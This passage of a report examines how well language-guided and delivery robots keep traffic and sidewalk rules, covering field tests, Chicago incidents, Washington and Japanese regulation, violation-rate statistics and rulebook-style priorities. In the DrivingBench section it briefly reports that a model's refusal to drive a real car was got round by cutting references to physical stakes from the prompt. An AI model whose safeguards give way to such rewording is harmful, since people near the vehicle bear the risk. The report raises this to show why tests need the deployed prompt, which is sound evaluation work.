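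Guo and colleagues also compared the models on recordings of people steering robots along real streets. Each model predicted the next five movements, and the score was the largest angle between its predictions and the person's actual movements, averaged over the recordings. At crossings, SocialNav was off by 8.8 degrees and CityWalker by 14.1. The researchers take the smaller error as a sign that SocialNav is closer to human walking norms. The angle measures direction, not timing, so it can show that a model heads for the crosswalk but not that it waits for the light.

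### Grass, rails and construction signs

Miki and colleagues tested more directly whether recognizing what is in view changes where a robot walks. They set every risk value from the VLM in their hiking robot, ROAM, to zero, so the robot had to navigate by the shape of the ground alone. They kept the robot and its walking software the same.

The robot navigated in three places, both with and without the risk values. On a campus, with the goal about 200 metres away, it kept to the road with the values and cut straight across the grass without them. Next to a railway, it stayed off the tracks with the values, but without them it crossed the rails and ended up in a dead end. On a path with snow on both sides, it stayed on the asphalt with the values and walked through the snow without them.

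The comparison isolates the effect of semantic information well because nothing else changed. But Miki and colleagues ran each version only once per place. A single run shows that the robot can stay off the tracks, but not how often it would. The three results are consistent with each other.

ROAM also followed written signs on a 1.2-kilometre campus course. One sign warned of road work in 10 metres and told walkers to keep off the path. The VLM marked the gravel path as high risk and the grass as preferred, and the robot detoured over the grass. It returned to the path after a second sign marked the end of the road work. A geometry-only planner walked into the construction site, and ViNT, which was following pictures taken before the site was set up, hit the barrier.

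ROAM had avoided grass in the earlier runs, so its route here was a response to the signs rather than a fixed preference. However, these signs gave written instructions in English, whereas a No Entry sign relies on a symbol. ROAM also needed a separate detector to pause the robot whenever a sign came into view, because it normally queried the VLM every 10 seconds, which could be too slow to catch a sign. This test also had one run per method.

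When barriers blocked the path in another test, the robot looked for a way round and then took a shortcut over the grass to rejoin its route. It could do this because the VLM had given the grass a soft cost, marking it as less preferred but not as high risk. The soft cost was useful here, but the same shortcut across a private lawn would be a violation.

The only field test with repeated trials used a mannequin lying on the path, with ten trials per condition. On the campus course, ROAM labelled the mannequin "human" and walked around it, while the geometry-only planner and ViNT stepped on it.

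A larger comparison used still images of 27 scenes, in which Miki and colleagues had marked the preferred ground by hand. Paths planned from ROAM's risk values stayed on preferred ground for 87% of their length, compared with 55% for a straight line to the goal. When the VLM chose the path itself, by naming image coordinates or picking from labelled points, the figure was between 30% and 67%, depending on the method. This suggests that the VLM was better at identifying grass and water than at drawing a route around them. The field system used an early version of GPT-4 with vision, and newer models may draw better routes.

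ROAM walked autonomously, but an operator set its route by clicking on a satellite image, not by giving it language instructions. On a 10.1-kilometre hike near Zermatt, it walked without help for 96.7% of the time. An operator had to make two major interventions, both at construction zones. In one, the VLM correctly named a fence, but the software that locates each label in the image did not outline the fence properly, and the robot walked into it. The 96.7% measures how rarely an operator had to intervene, so crossing a forbidden lawn would not have lowered it unless an operator stepped in.

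### Language-guided trips through Zurich

Patel and colleagues come closest to testing vision-and-language navigation on real streets, because their robot turns map directions into short natural-language commands and then follows them. Besides the trip to Starbucks, it completed two trips of 248 and 312 metres through the old town without intervention. On a fourth trip, of 1.37 kilometres, an operator twice replaced a command but never steered the robot directly.

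On one old-town trip, the robot's estimate of its position drifted up to 12.7 metres from the route as it approached a crosswalk. It still crossed on the stripes because it drew its path on the camera image. A robot that relied on satellite coordinates could have aimed for the wrong side of the street.

The four trips total about 2.35 kilometres. No other system attempted them, and Patel and colleagues counted crosswalk violations only in simulation. In those tests, fewer than 6% of their robot's crossings were outside the stripes, compared with 55% for CityWalker with the same motion controller and perfect position data. The simulation had no traffic or pedestrians, so it compared where the robots crossed but not when they chose to cross.

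The real robot could not reliably obey traffic lights either. A new command took effect about three seconds after the camera captured the image it was based on, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the system therefore cannot handle stopping at a red light. Three of the four trips nevertheless count as 100% autonomous, including the one on which the operator paused the robot to check for a tram.

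### Frontier models in a real car

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested whether general-purpose VLMs could drive a Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course marked by cones in a parking lot. Each model received camera images and a written prompt to reach the area marked by blue cones. It set the steering, the speed and how long each command should last. The car could keep moving while the model worked out its next command. A safety driver sat with a foot over the brake.

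Each model had up to three attempts within one conversation:

| Model | Furthest progress along the course |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100%, on the second attempt |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% |
| Grok 4.6 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% |

*DrivingBench* does not measure compliance with traffic rules. The course had no traffic signs, signals or pedestrians, and the main score is the furthest point the car reached while within 4 metres of the course's centre line. The line of cones was the closest thing to a rule, and the scoring applied it loosely. On its first attempt, GPT-6 Astra swung up to 5.4 metres wide before recovering, and still scored 49%. With a limit of 3 metres, it would have scored 17%.

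Eight of the 11 attempts ended at the first turn, where the models misjudged which side of a cone line the lane was on. This mistake is relevant to rule-keeping at roadworks, where a model can detect every cone and still enter the closed side.

GPT-5.6 Sol assumed that a cone's colour showed which side of the lane it marked. It identified this mistake after its second attempt and began the third by saying it would ignore the colours, but it got no further than before. A model can therefore describe the right behaviour and then fail to produce it, which is one reason to be cautious about tests that consist only of questions about rules. *DrivingBench* used only one conversation per model, so it cannot show how common this is.

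Response times were also a problem. GPT-6 Astra typically took about 4.9 seconds to issue a command, and Claude Fable 5.1 took 22.2. With GPT-6 Astra, the car usually moved about 4 metres before it received a command based on the latest image. Patel and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they replayed 957 decisions from their simulated trips. GPT-6 Sol made an error serious enough to end the trip in 3.2% of decisions, compared with 5.1% for the model that their robot used, but it took 4.5 seconds per decision instead of 1.4, and a traffic light can change in the extra time.

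While developing the test, Ramabadran and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra often refused to control a real car. Assurances about the safety driver did not help, but the model drove after the researchers cut most references to the physical stakes from the prompt and tools. Because wording can change what a model is willing to do, a test of rule compliance would need to use the same prompt as the deployed robot.

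### People who make room for robots

In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) recorded six hours of video of two cleaning systems that were already part of daily life at a large European airport. Staff started the robots, which then cleaned autonomously. The robots had to move among people who had never dealt with them before, although they did not make deliveries or follow spoken routes.

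Brown and colleagues found that the robots had trouble adjusting to people's paths, recognising who was walking together, and understanding what people were using a space for. In one example, which they call the halting problem, a robot stops abruptly, a passer-by stops too, and neither the robot's position nor its movement shows who should go first. The robot would score well on many of the metrics used in simulation, because it hit nobody and kept its distance.

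Brown and colleagues used moments of trouble to understand what robots lack. They explicitly did not set out to evaluate the machines, and the study was not designed to produce a failure rate. The videos are good evidence that such problems occur outside the laboratory, but they do not show how many encounters went smoothly.

Brown and colleagues also review earlier fieldwork on delivery robots. Weinberg and colleagues observed a pilot programme in Pittsburgh and highlighted the many brief encounters a robot has as it travels through a city. In Tallinn, Dobrosovestnova and colleagues watched passers-by free robots stuck in the snow. Across studies in Europe, the United States and South Korea, people repeatedly cleared a path for delivery robots or changed their own. The operators presented these robots as fully autonomous, but the robots depended partly on the cooperation of strangers.

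This help can hide a robot's failures to give way on real streets, as it can in simulation. If people step aside for a robot, probably nobody reports it, and the company records an ordinary delivery.

### Delivery robots in Chicago

Chicago has about 100 delivery robots, all from Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*. Coco received its licence in November 2024 and Serve launched in September 2025, as CBS News reported.

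The City of Boston describes sidewalk delivery robots as usually self-driving or controlled by an operator who watches through the cameras. In Chicago, people monitor the robots and can step in when complications arise, according to GRASP Lab's page. News reports of incidents often leave unclear who was in control at the time. There is also no public evidence that either company uses a VLN agent. The incidents therefore show what can go wrong when robots share a sidewalk with people, but they can't be used to estimate how often a language-guided robot would fail.

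A 33-year-old man said that he tripped over a Serve robot in autumn 2025 while trying to catch a bus and needed stitches and a tetanus shot, according to the Chicago Tribune (2026). Serve's representative said that the man walked away with no visible marks, but added that the company later processed a claim. The Tribune's report does not establish whether the robot was driving itself, and the man's fall does not in itself mean that the robot broke a rule.

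City records also cover harm to the robots. The Tribune found entries for a Coco robot recovered from a canal in July and for three Serve robots that people apparently flipped over in December. Two of the three were stationary at the time. The total number of entries is therefore not a count of robot failures.

In March 2026, a Serve robot and a Coco robot each smashed a glass panel of a bus shelter, within days of each other. OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the robots as autonomous and records no injuries. A company spokesperson told Popular Science that the cause of the bus stop crash was unrelated to geolocation. Both crashes were failures of collision avoidance, since a shelter is an obstacle whether or not any rule applies to it. The glass may have made the shelters harder to avoid; a baseline model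 in SocNav Bench also ran into glass walls.

The cluster of Coco robots that blocked a Chicago sidewalk on 31 August 2026 had a different cause. In ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026), Coco blamed a deployment error and said the robots were back to normal within minutes. It said it had since fixed the routing behaviour and added safeguards. By that account, the company's software misrouted several robots, and better sign-reading on each robot would not have prevented the blockage. In its statement, Coco did not say whether the robots were driving themselves when they bunched up.

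Evidence about crossings is more limited. Popular Science mentions social media videos of robots from various brands struggling to cross streets. Such videos can show that a robot hesitated in the road, but they usually don't show whether software or a remote operator was driving it.

Complaints about blocked sidewalks are common. In ABC7 Chicago's *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes*, a man in Lincoln Park described robots waiting outside a restaurant and taking up much of the sidewalk. Josh Robertson, who started the petition, cited reports of obstruction and of collisions with people, pets and cyclists. An obstruction that most pedestrians can step around may force a wheelchair user to turn back or look for a ramp to the road. The petition asks the city to release its findings on safety and the Americans with Disabilities Act, according to Axios' *Some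 Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025).

Road vehicles also have trouble with temporary restrictions, so the problem is not limited to small robots or research prototypes. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). These cars are not known to be language-guided, so the case doesn't show how often a VLN robot would do the same.

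### Reports without a denominator

Calculating a violation rate requires counts of both violations and exposures, such as red lights or encounters with people. The public record in Chicago contains neither count.

Residents had submitted more than 350 incident reports through the petition's website by 8 December 2025, according to Axios, and more than 1,000 by May 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The total is cumulative, and more robots, more publicity or a longer period of operation would each add reports, so the increase does not mean that the robots got worse.

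The total is a poor measure of how often problems occur. If about 650 new reports arrived over those five months and the fleet stayed at 100 robots, there was roughly one report per robot every three weeks. That might be one problem in hundreds of street crossings or one in ten. The reports also cover different kinds of events, and some may describe the same event, while other events go unreported. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that the few known problems with the robots have come to light through lawsuits and residents who collect reports themselves.

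Two invented companies show why a count of reports cannot replace a rate:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights met per day | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share crossed on red | 1% | 0.01% |
| Violations per day | 100 | 1 |
| Share of violations that someone reports | 1% | 100% |
| Reports per day | 1 | 1 |

Company A breaks the rule 100 times as often, but the public would receive the same number of reports about both companies. Serious accidents, such as a shattered bus shelter, are more likely to come to light than violations that leave no trace, such as a robot crossing an empty street on red. Making it easier to complain can also raise the number of reports. Chicago added a category for delivery robots to its 311 service line in December 2025, according to GRASP Lab's page.

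Companies publish some distance figures. A company statement in Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents* refers to more than 1 million miles of deliveries. Distance is a reasonable denominator for collisions with fixed objects but a poor one for red-light violations, because one robot could travel a mile along an uninterrupted sidewalk while another crossed ten streets over the same distance. A company's total may also cover several cities, so it can't be used on its own to calculate an incident rate for Chicago.

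Operators could supply some of the missing numbers. Chicago's transport department told WBEZ that two city offices review monthly reports from Coco and Serve. If those reports listed crossings, red lights and remote interventions alongside incidents, the city could calculate separate rates for robots driving themselves and for robots under remote control. To learn about VLN agents, it would also need to know which robots, if any, used one.

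## From violation rates to a deployment requirement

A city could require companies to show that their robots follow the rules before allowing the robots on its sidewalks. The city would need to set a maximum violation rate for each rule and have a way to test whether a robot exceeds it. Washington State and Japan regulate sidewalk robots in some detail, but neither sets such a rate.

### What two legal systems require

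Washington's rules for delivery robots are in the state code chapter *Personal Delivery Devices* (Washington State Legislature, 2023). Japan amended its Road Traffic Act in 2022 to cover "remotely operated small vehicles", effective 1 April 2023. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) outlines the changes in *令和４年改正道路交通法（遠隔操作型小型車の交通方法等）の概要*.

| | Washington State | Japan |
|---|---|---|
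| Top speed | 6 miles an hour (about 10 km/h) | 6 km/h |
| Size | Under 120 pounds (54 kg) without cargo | At most 120 cm long, 70 cm wide and 120 cm high |
| Permitted ground | Sidewalks and crosswalks, with an exception where no sidewalk is accessible | The same places as pedestrians |
| Human oversight | An operator who controls or monitors the robot | A remote operator, plus a stop button on the robot |
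| Before operating | A self-certification form every year | Notice to the prefecture's public safety commission |
| After a violation | A fine no higher than for a parking violation | Instructions from the commission, which can include a suspension |

Japanese robots must obey pedestrian signals and signs, use crosswalks and give way to pedestrians. Washington's chapter requires companies to follow local regulations and makes it an infraction for a robot to break the state's general traffic rules, but it has no rule of its own about signals or giving way. The statute in the Florida Senate's *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* explicitly requires robots to obey all traffic and pedestrian signals and yield to pedestrians on the sidewalk or crosswalk.

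Japan has also specified some of the signs that bind robots. According to Ishikawa Prefectural Police's *道路交通法の一部を改正する法律の施行に伴う交通警察の運営について* (2023), a circular to officers, the government redefined the "closed to traffic" and "bicycles only" signs to exclude these robots too. It also created a supplementary plate that can limit a sign to robots or exempt them from it. A robot in Japan therefore has to read the plate as well as the main sign.

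Approval in both places relies mainly on paperwork. Washington's form requires names and addresses, the company's own statement that it is insured, a list of robots, and the previous year's incidents and traffic infractions. It does not require the number of street crossings, so the state collects violations without exposures. In Japan, the notice must come with documents about the robot's construction and performance, such as a certificate that it meets an industry standard. Kagoshima Prefectural Police's *遠隔操作型小型車の遠隔操作による通行の届出に関する解釈について* (2023) explains that the procedure is light because trials around the country had shown that, with certain safety measures, the robots could travel in the same way as pedestrians, so a general ban was unnecessary.

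Washington's fine works like a soft cost. If it were $50 and the police noticed one violation in 1,000, each violation would cost the company five cents on average. In urgent cases, Japanese police can intervene more directly by stopping or moving a robot that is seriously endangering or obstructing traffic.

International standards do not yet fill the gap. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2024) published Part 1 of ISO 4448, its series on robots in public places, but that part is only an overview. Part 3 covers how a robot anticipates risks at middle distance. ISO registered it as a new project on 4 May 2026, and a working group has prepared a draft. According to the ISO proposal, robots that plan only two or three seconds ahead make sudden corrections that unsettle people, so Part 3 is likely to concern courtesy more than signs. Part 7, on behaviour on human pathways,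 would be closer to a test of rule-keeping, but on 2 May 2024 ISO registered it only as a proposal for a new project. ISO's separate draft revision of the safety standard for service robots, *Robotics* (2024), contains no requirements for taking part in road traffic.

### From one exposure to a whole trip

A violation rate per exposure can look small and still mean that most trips include a violation. If each exposure carries the same independent chance p of a violation, the chance of at least one in n exposures is

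P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The lowest constraint violation rate (CVR) in Wen and colleagues' main results was 12.47%, for FLAME with the rule checker at level 1. The table shows what this rate and some lower ones would mean for trips of different lengths.

| Chance of a violation per exposure | 5 exposures | 10 exposures | 30 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.47% | 49% | 74% | 98% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 26% |
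| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

To keep violations to one trip in 100, a robot with ten exposures per trip would need a violation rate of about 0.1% per exposure, which is 125 times lower than 12.47%. The rule checker lowered FLAME's rate at level 1 by a factor of 1.7.

The 74% is an illustration rather than a forecast, because CVR is an average of each trip's ratio. That average equals the chance of a violation per exposure only in special cases, such as when every trip has the same number of exposures. If FLAME did worse on trips with few exposures, 12.47% would overstate its chance of breaking a rule at a typical exposure.

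CVR is also calculated per step near a sign rather than per sign. If each sign gives three exposures and the agent can break its rule only once, a CVR of 12.47% means the agent disobeys about 37% of signs and has a 99% chance of disobeying at least one of ten. The formula therefore requires exposures to be counted in the same way as in the test that produced the rate.

Independence is the least realistic assumption. An agent that misreads one no-left-turn sign will probably misread the next, so violations are likely to cluster. In the extreme case, the agent breaks the rule at every exposure on 12.47% of its trips and never on the others. Its chance of at least one violation per trip is then 12.47% instead of 74%. The average number of violations is the safer figure for a regulator because it does not depend on independence. Ten exposures at 12.47% give an average of 1.25 violations per trip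 in either case.

The average is also easier to apply to a fleet. A fleet that meets 10,000 red lights a day would cross on red ten times a day at a violation rate of 0.1%, and once a day at 0.01%. Whether ten is acceptable depends on what happens at those crossings, so the right threshold can't be calculated.

### How many exposures a test needs

Suppose a robot meets n red lights and obeys them all. This supports a violation rate below p at 95% confidence if a robot with rate p would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record:

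(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For p = 0.1%, n is about 3,000. A single violation during the test raises the number considerably.

| Rate to support | Exposures needed with no violations | Exposures needed with one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | About 300 | About 470 |
| Below 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| Below 0.01% | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

Most published trials on real streets are far too small to show that a robot meets a deployment requirement for violation rates. SocialNav succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts at a street crossing, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Those successes measured arrival rather than compliance, but even 20 crossings without a violation would only support a violation rate below about 14%.

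A robot's true violation rate also has to be well below the limit for it to be likely to pass. At 0.05%, half the limit, a robot has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 exposures without a violation. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%. A regulator could allow a few violations in a longer test, which would fail fewer good robots but cost more.

A robot that meets 30 red lights a day would take 100 days to reach 3,000, while a fleet of a hundred such robots would take one day. For a research group with one robot that meets ten red lights an hour, the same test takes 300 hours. Japan once used a threshold of about this size. Before the amendment, according to METI, the police had a simplified permit procedure for robots with at least 240 hours of past operation. At ten red lights an hour, that would have been 2,400 exposures. The threshold did not limit violations, and the police abolished the procedure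 when the new system took effect.

The 3,000 exposures have to be varied. If a robot passes the same ten crossings 300 times each, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave at an eleventh with a partly hidden signal. The test also has to cover each rule separately, since a robot's behavior at thousands of green and red lights doesn't show how it responds to a police officer's raised hand. Such situations are so rare on ordinary deliveries that testers would have to stage them.

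Simulators can produce thousands of staged encounters cheaply, but FlowPilot did worse at real crosswalks than at simulated ones, so simulated violation rates need to be checked on real streets. The people or software reviewing the recordings can also miss violations. If they catch only half, 3,000 exposures with no detected violations support a claim that the rate is below 0.2%, rather than below 0.1%. A robot with an updated navigation model is also, strictly speaking, a different robot from the one tested, so a regulator would have to decide which updates require a new test, or accept monitoring during operation as part of the evidence.

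### Violations that differ in harm

A single limit of 0.1% would treat clipping the corner of a lawn the same as driving into traffic. The robot's weight and speed matter too. Pennsylvania allows delivery robots of up to 550 pounds to travel on the sidewalk at up to 12 miles an hour, according to Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pennsylvania legalizes autonomous delivery robots, classifies them as pedestrians*. At those limits, a robot has about 18 times the kinetic energy of an unloaded Washington robot at its own limits, so the same failure to give way could do far more damage.

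Counting violations can score a dangerous action the same as a safer one. Suppose a robot is halfway across an 8-metre road when the light turns red. At 1.1 metres a second, it needs 3.6 seconds to finish crossing. If it freezes, as Gemini often did in simulation, it might stand in the road for 40 seconds. A rule that only records whether the robot was in the road on red scores both actions the same, while a rule that measures the seconds spent there scores freezing about 11 times worse.

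Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars, define rules in this graded way in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule is a function r that gives every possible outcome x a number, with r(x) = 0 for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. For a speed limit, the number could be the time spent above it. For a collision with a person, it could be the energy transferred to the person's body, so that the car brakes as hard as possible even when it can no longer avoid breaking the rule.

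### Ranking the rules

A rulebook is a set of such rules in order of priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less badly. When every rule has its own rank, this means comparing the outcomes on the top rule first and moving to the next rule only if they tie.

In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car is about to hit an obstacle and can avoid it only by crossing a double line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses.

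A rulebook avoids the main weaknesses of soft costs and hard constraints. If it ranks travel time last, no amount of saved time can justify breaking a traffic rule. It also forbids no outcome outright, so the robot always has a least bad option.

Under strict ranking, though, a top rule of minimising danger would favour keeping the robot in its depot, because any movement on a street carries some risk. Thresholds can prevent this. For example, the danger score could stay at zero as long as the robot keeps a set distance from moving vehicles. The clearance rule in one of Censi and colleagues' driving examples works this way. Someone then has to choose the distance, which determines how cautious the robot is.

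The order is also a value judgement. Another of the paper's examples gives avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault priority over avoiding collisions that others cause. The car therefore hits an object in its own lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle. That seems reasonable in this case, but the same order could make a robot accept a worse injury to a cyclist because the cyclist would be at fault. Censi and colleagues suggest that nationwide regulations, based on public discussion, should ideally set the priorities.

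Regulators can leave two rules unranked against each other, which leaves some choices to the company. Censi and colleagues prove that certain later additions, such as ranking two previously unranked rules or adding a new rule at the bottom, never reverse a strict preference that the original rulebook established. A state could therefore fix the order of the safety rules and let each city add its own courtesy norms below them.

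### A blocked sidewalk

Suppose scaffolding blocks 15 metres of sidewalk and the only way round is the road. The robot has three options, scored here with invented numbers:

| Option | Seconds in the path of a moving vehicle | Metres on the road | Failed deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the scaffolding | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Enter the road at once | 3 | 15 | 0 |
| Wait for a gap in traffic, then follow the edge of the road | 0 | 15 | 0 |

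If the robot ranks avoiding danger first, staying off the road second and delivery third, it stops at the scaffolding. If delivery ranks above staying off the road, with avoiding danger still first, it waits for a gap in traffic and goes around. Under either order, it does not enter the road without waiting.

Ranking delivery above a traffic rule lets the robot go round the scaffolding, but it would also let the robot drive down a No Entry street whenever that was the only way to reach the customer. It is better to write the exception into the rule. If the second column counted only the metres the robot travelled unlawfully on the road, going round after waiting for a gap in traffic could score zero there, and the robot would do so even if delivery were ranked last.

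The law already contains exceptions of this kind. Under Washington's *RCW 46.61.250*, when the sidewalk is inaccessible, a robot must use an accessible shoulder if there is one. Otherwise it must keep as near as practicable to the outside edge of the road, facing traffic, and move clear of oncoming vehicles when it can. The state's chapter on delivery robots allows this only where the adjacent road's speed limit is below 45 miles an hour.

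Japan's *Road Traffic Act* (1960), in Japanese Law Translation's pre-amendment version, lets pedestrians leave the sidewalk when roadworks or other compelling circumstances make it unusable. Osaka Prefectural Police's *遠隔操作者に対する指示の基準* (criteria for instructing remote operators) applies the same exception to robots. Officers are to order a robot back onto the sidewalk only if no exception applies.

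Jurisdictions differ in details that affect how a robot should travel. Utah Legislature's *HB0277* (2020) also allows a robot at the edge of a road to enter the main lane briefly to get past a parked car or other obstacle, but requires it to travel in the same direction as the traffic, so a robot that learned to go round obstacles in Washington would be on the wrong side of the road in Utah.

The exception depends on the robot correctly judging whether the sidewalk is impassable. A robot that mistakes a puddle or a group of people for a blockage would enter the road without justification, while one that never recognises a blockage would wait at the scaffolding indefinitely. A test should include both passable and impassable sidewalks and report the two errors separately. Neither of the Washington provisions defines "accessible", so the testers would also have to decide how narrow a gap must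 be before a robot may leave the sidewalk.

### How strict to be

One argument for strict compliance is that current systems judge exceptions badly. Vision-language models often misjudged when to yield in still scenes, and a robot allowed to break rules for a good reason will sometimes break them without one. Strict rules are also easier to test, because reviewers only need to establish what the robot did, not whether its reason was good enough. They also make the robot easier for people to predict. When a small, slow robot on a wide sidewalk is unsure, stopping usually does no more harm than delaying a meal delivery.

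However, a stopped robot is itself an obstacle, especially to wheelchair users, and in a crosswalk it may be in the path of traffic. Strictly obeying the most visible rule can also be unlawful. Japan's Road Traffic Act allows a police officer to give hand signals that contradict the traffic light, and road users must then follow the officer. A robot that obeyed only the light would break the law when an officer had judged the light unsafe or unsuitable.

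Much of this disagreement goes away if strict compliance means following the whole law, including its exceptions, and not just the nearest sign. The remaining disagreement is about emergencies that no exception covers, such as when a robot has to cross a forbidden lawn to get out of the way of a car. In these cases, a rule against collisions should outrank the rule the robot has to break. There is little reason to let delivery or speed outrank any traffic rule, since the company gains from the violation while other people bear the risk.

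Under this position, a robot must still recognise an officer's gestures as well as read signs. The models in the simulated sidewalk tests rarely responded correctly even to a gesturing pedestrian. Until a robot can recognise an officer's gestures, someone else has to handle the exceptions.

### Remote operators

A person watching through the cameras could recognise the officer, judge whether the sidewalk is passable and steer the robot round the scaffolding. Japanese rules require that the operator be able to do this. Shimane Prefectural Police's *遠隔操作型小型車の遠隔操作による通行の届出等に関する事務処理要領について* (2024) specifies that the operator must be able to move the robot forward and back, stop it, change its speed and turn it, and that a remote pause function is not enough. Washington accepts an operator who only monitors, and its chapter sets no limit on how many robots one person may watch.

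An operator can prevent a violation only by noticing it in time. At the top speed Washington allows, a robot covers 8 metres in three seconds, so an operator who took that long to react would stop it only after it had crossed an 8-metre road. To cut the violation rate from 12.47% to 0.1%, operators would have to prevent more than 99% of the agent's violations. If the rate started at 1%, they would have to prevent 90%.

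The robot could ask for help, but only if it detects that it needs it. The D.C. Council's *Code of the District of Columbia* requires a system that alerts the operator to a technical failure or lost connection. The operator must then take direct control, and if that is impossible, the robot must stop safely off the road. This rule suits a broken robot, but an agent that confidently misreads a No Entry sign has neither failed technically nor lost its connection, so it would not alert the operator.

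Workload limits the operator as well. The best model on the long simulated sidewalk routes would have needed a person to take over about once every two minutes. Someone responsible for ten such robots would get a request every 12 seconds on average, and some requests would arrive together. Commercial robots may need far less help, but their operators' workload is not public. Remote operation works best as a backup for an agent that already keeps most rules and reliably stops somewhere safe when it is uncertain. A deployment test should therefore use the planned number of robots per operator and record what the agent would have done without the operator.

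### Restricted routes

Restricting a robot to chosen routes lowers the number of exposures but not the chance of a violation at each one, so a weak agent can still break rules often on an easy route. If a route has two exposures instead of ten, the chance of at least one violation falls from 74% to 23% at a violation rate of 12.47% per exposure, and from 9.6% to 2% at a rate of 1%.

Some laws already restrict robots' routes. Utah bars delivery robots from roads with a speed limit of 45 miles an hour or higher, according to the state code reproduced by Counsel Stack. Auburn, Washington, restricts crosswalk use based on what the robot can do. A robot may use a crosswalk with a push-button signal only if it can press the button or follow the signal. At crosswalks that provide flags for pedestrians to carry, the robot must be able to use one or have a flag that is at least as visible.

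A second advantage of a fixed route is that staff can map every permanent sign and crossing, so the robot no longer depends on its cameras to read them. Testing also becomes more manageable. If the company asks for permission to use only 30 crossings, 100 passes over each give direct evidence about the places where the robot will operate. But the map cannot include temporary closures, so the robot still has to detect them or stop when the street no longer matches the map.

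This limit may be acceptable for a delivery company with regular customers. It makes a robot that follows spoken directions much less useful, however, because the main use of such a robot is to go where nobody has planned a route. A blind person with a robot guide dog, for example, may want to visit a new café on a street that the manufacturer has never surveyed. Either the robot or a remote operator would then have to read the signs and signals along the way.
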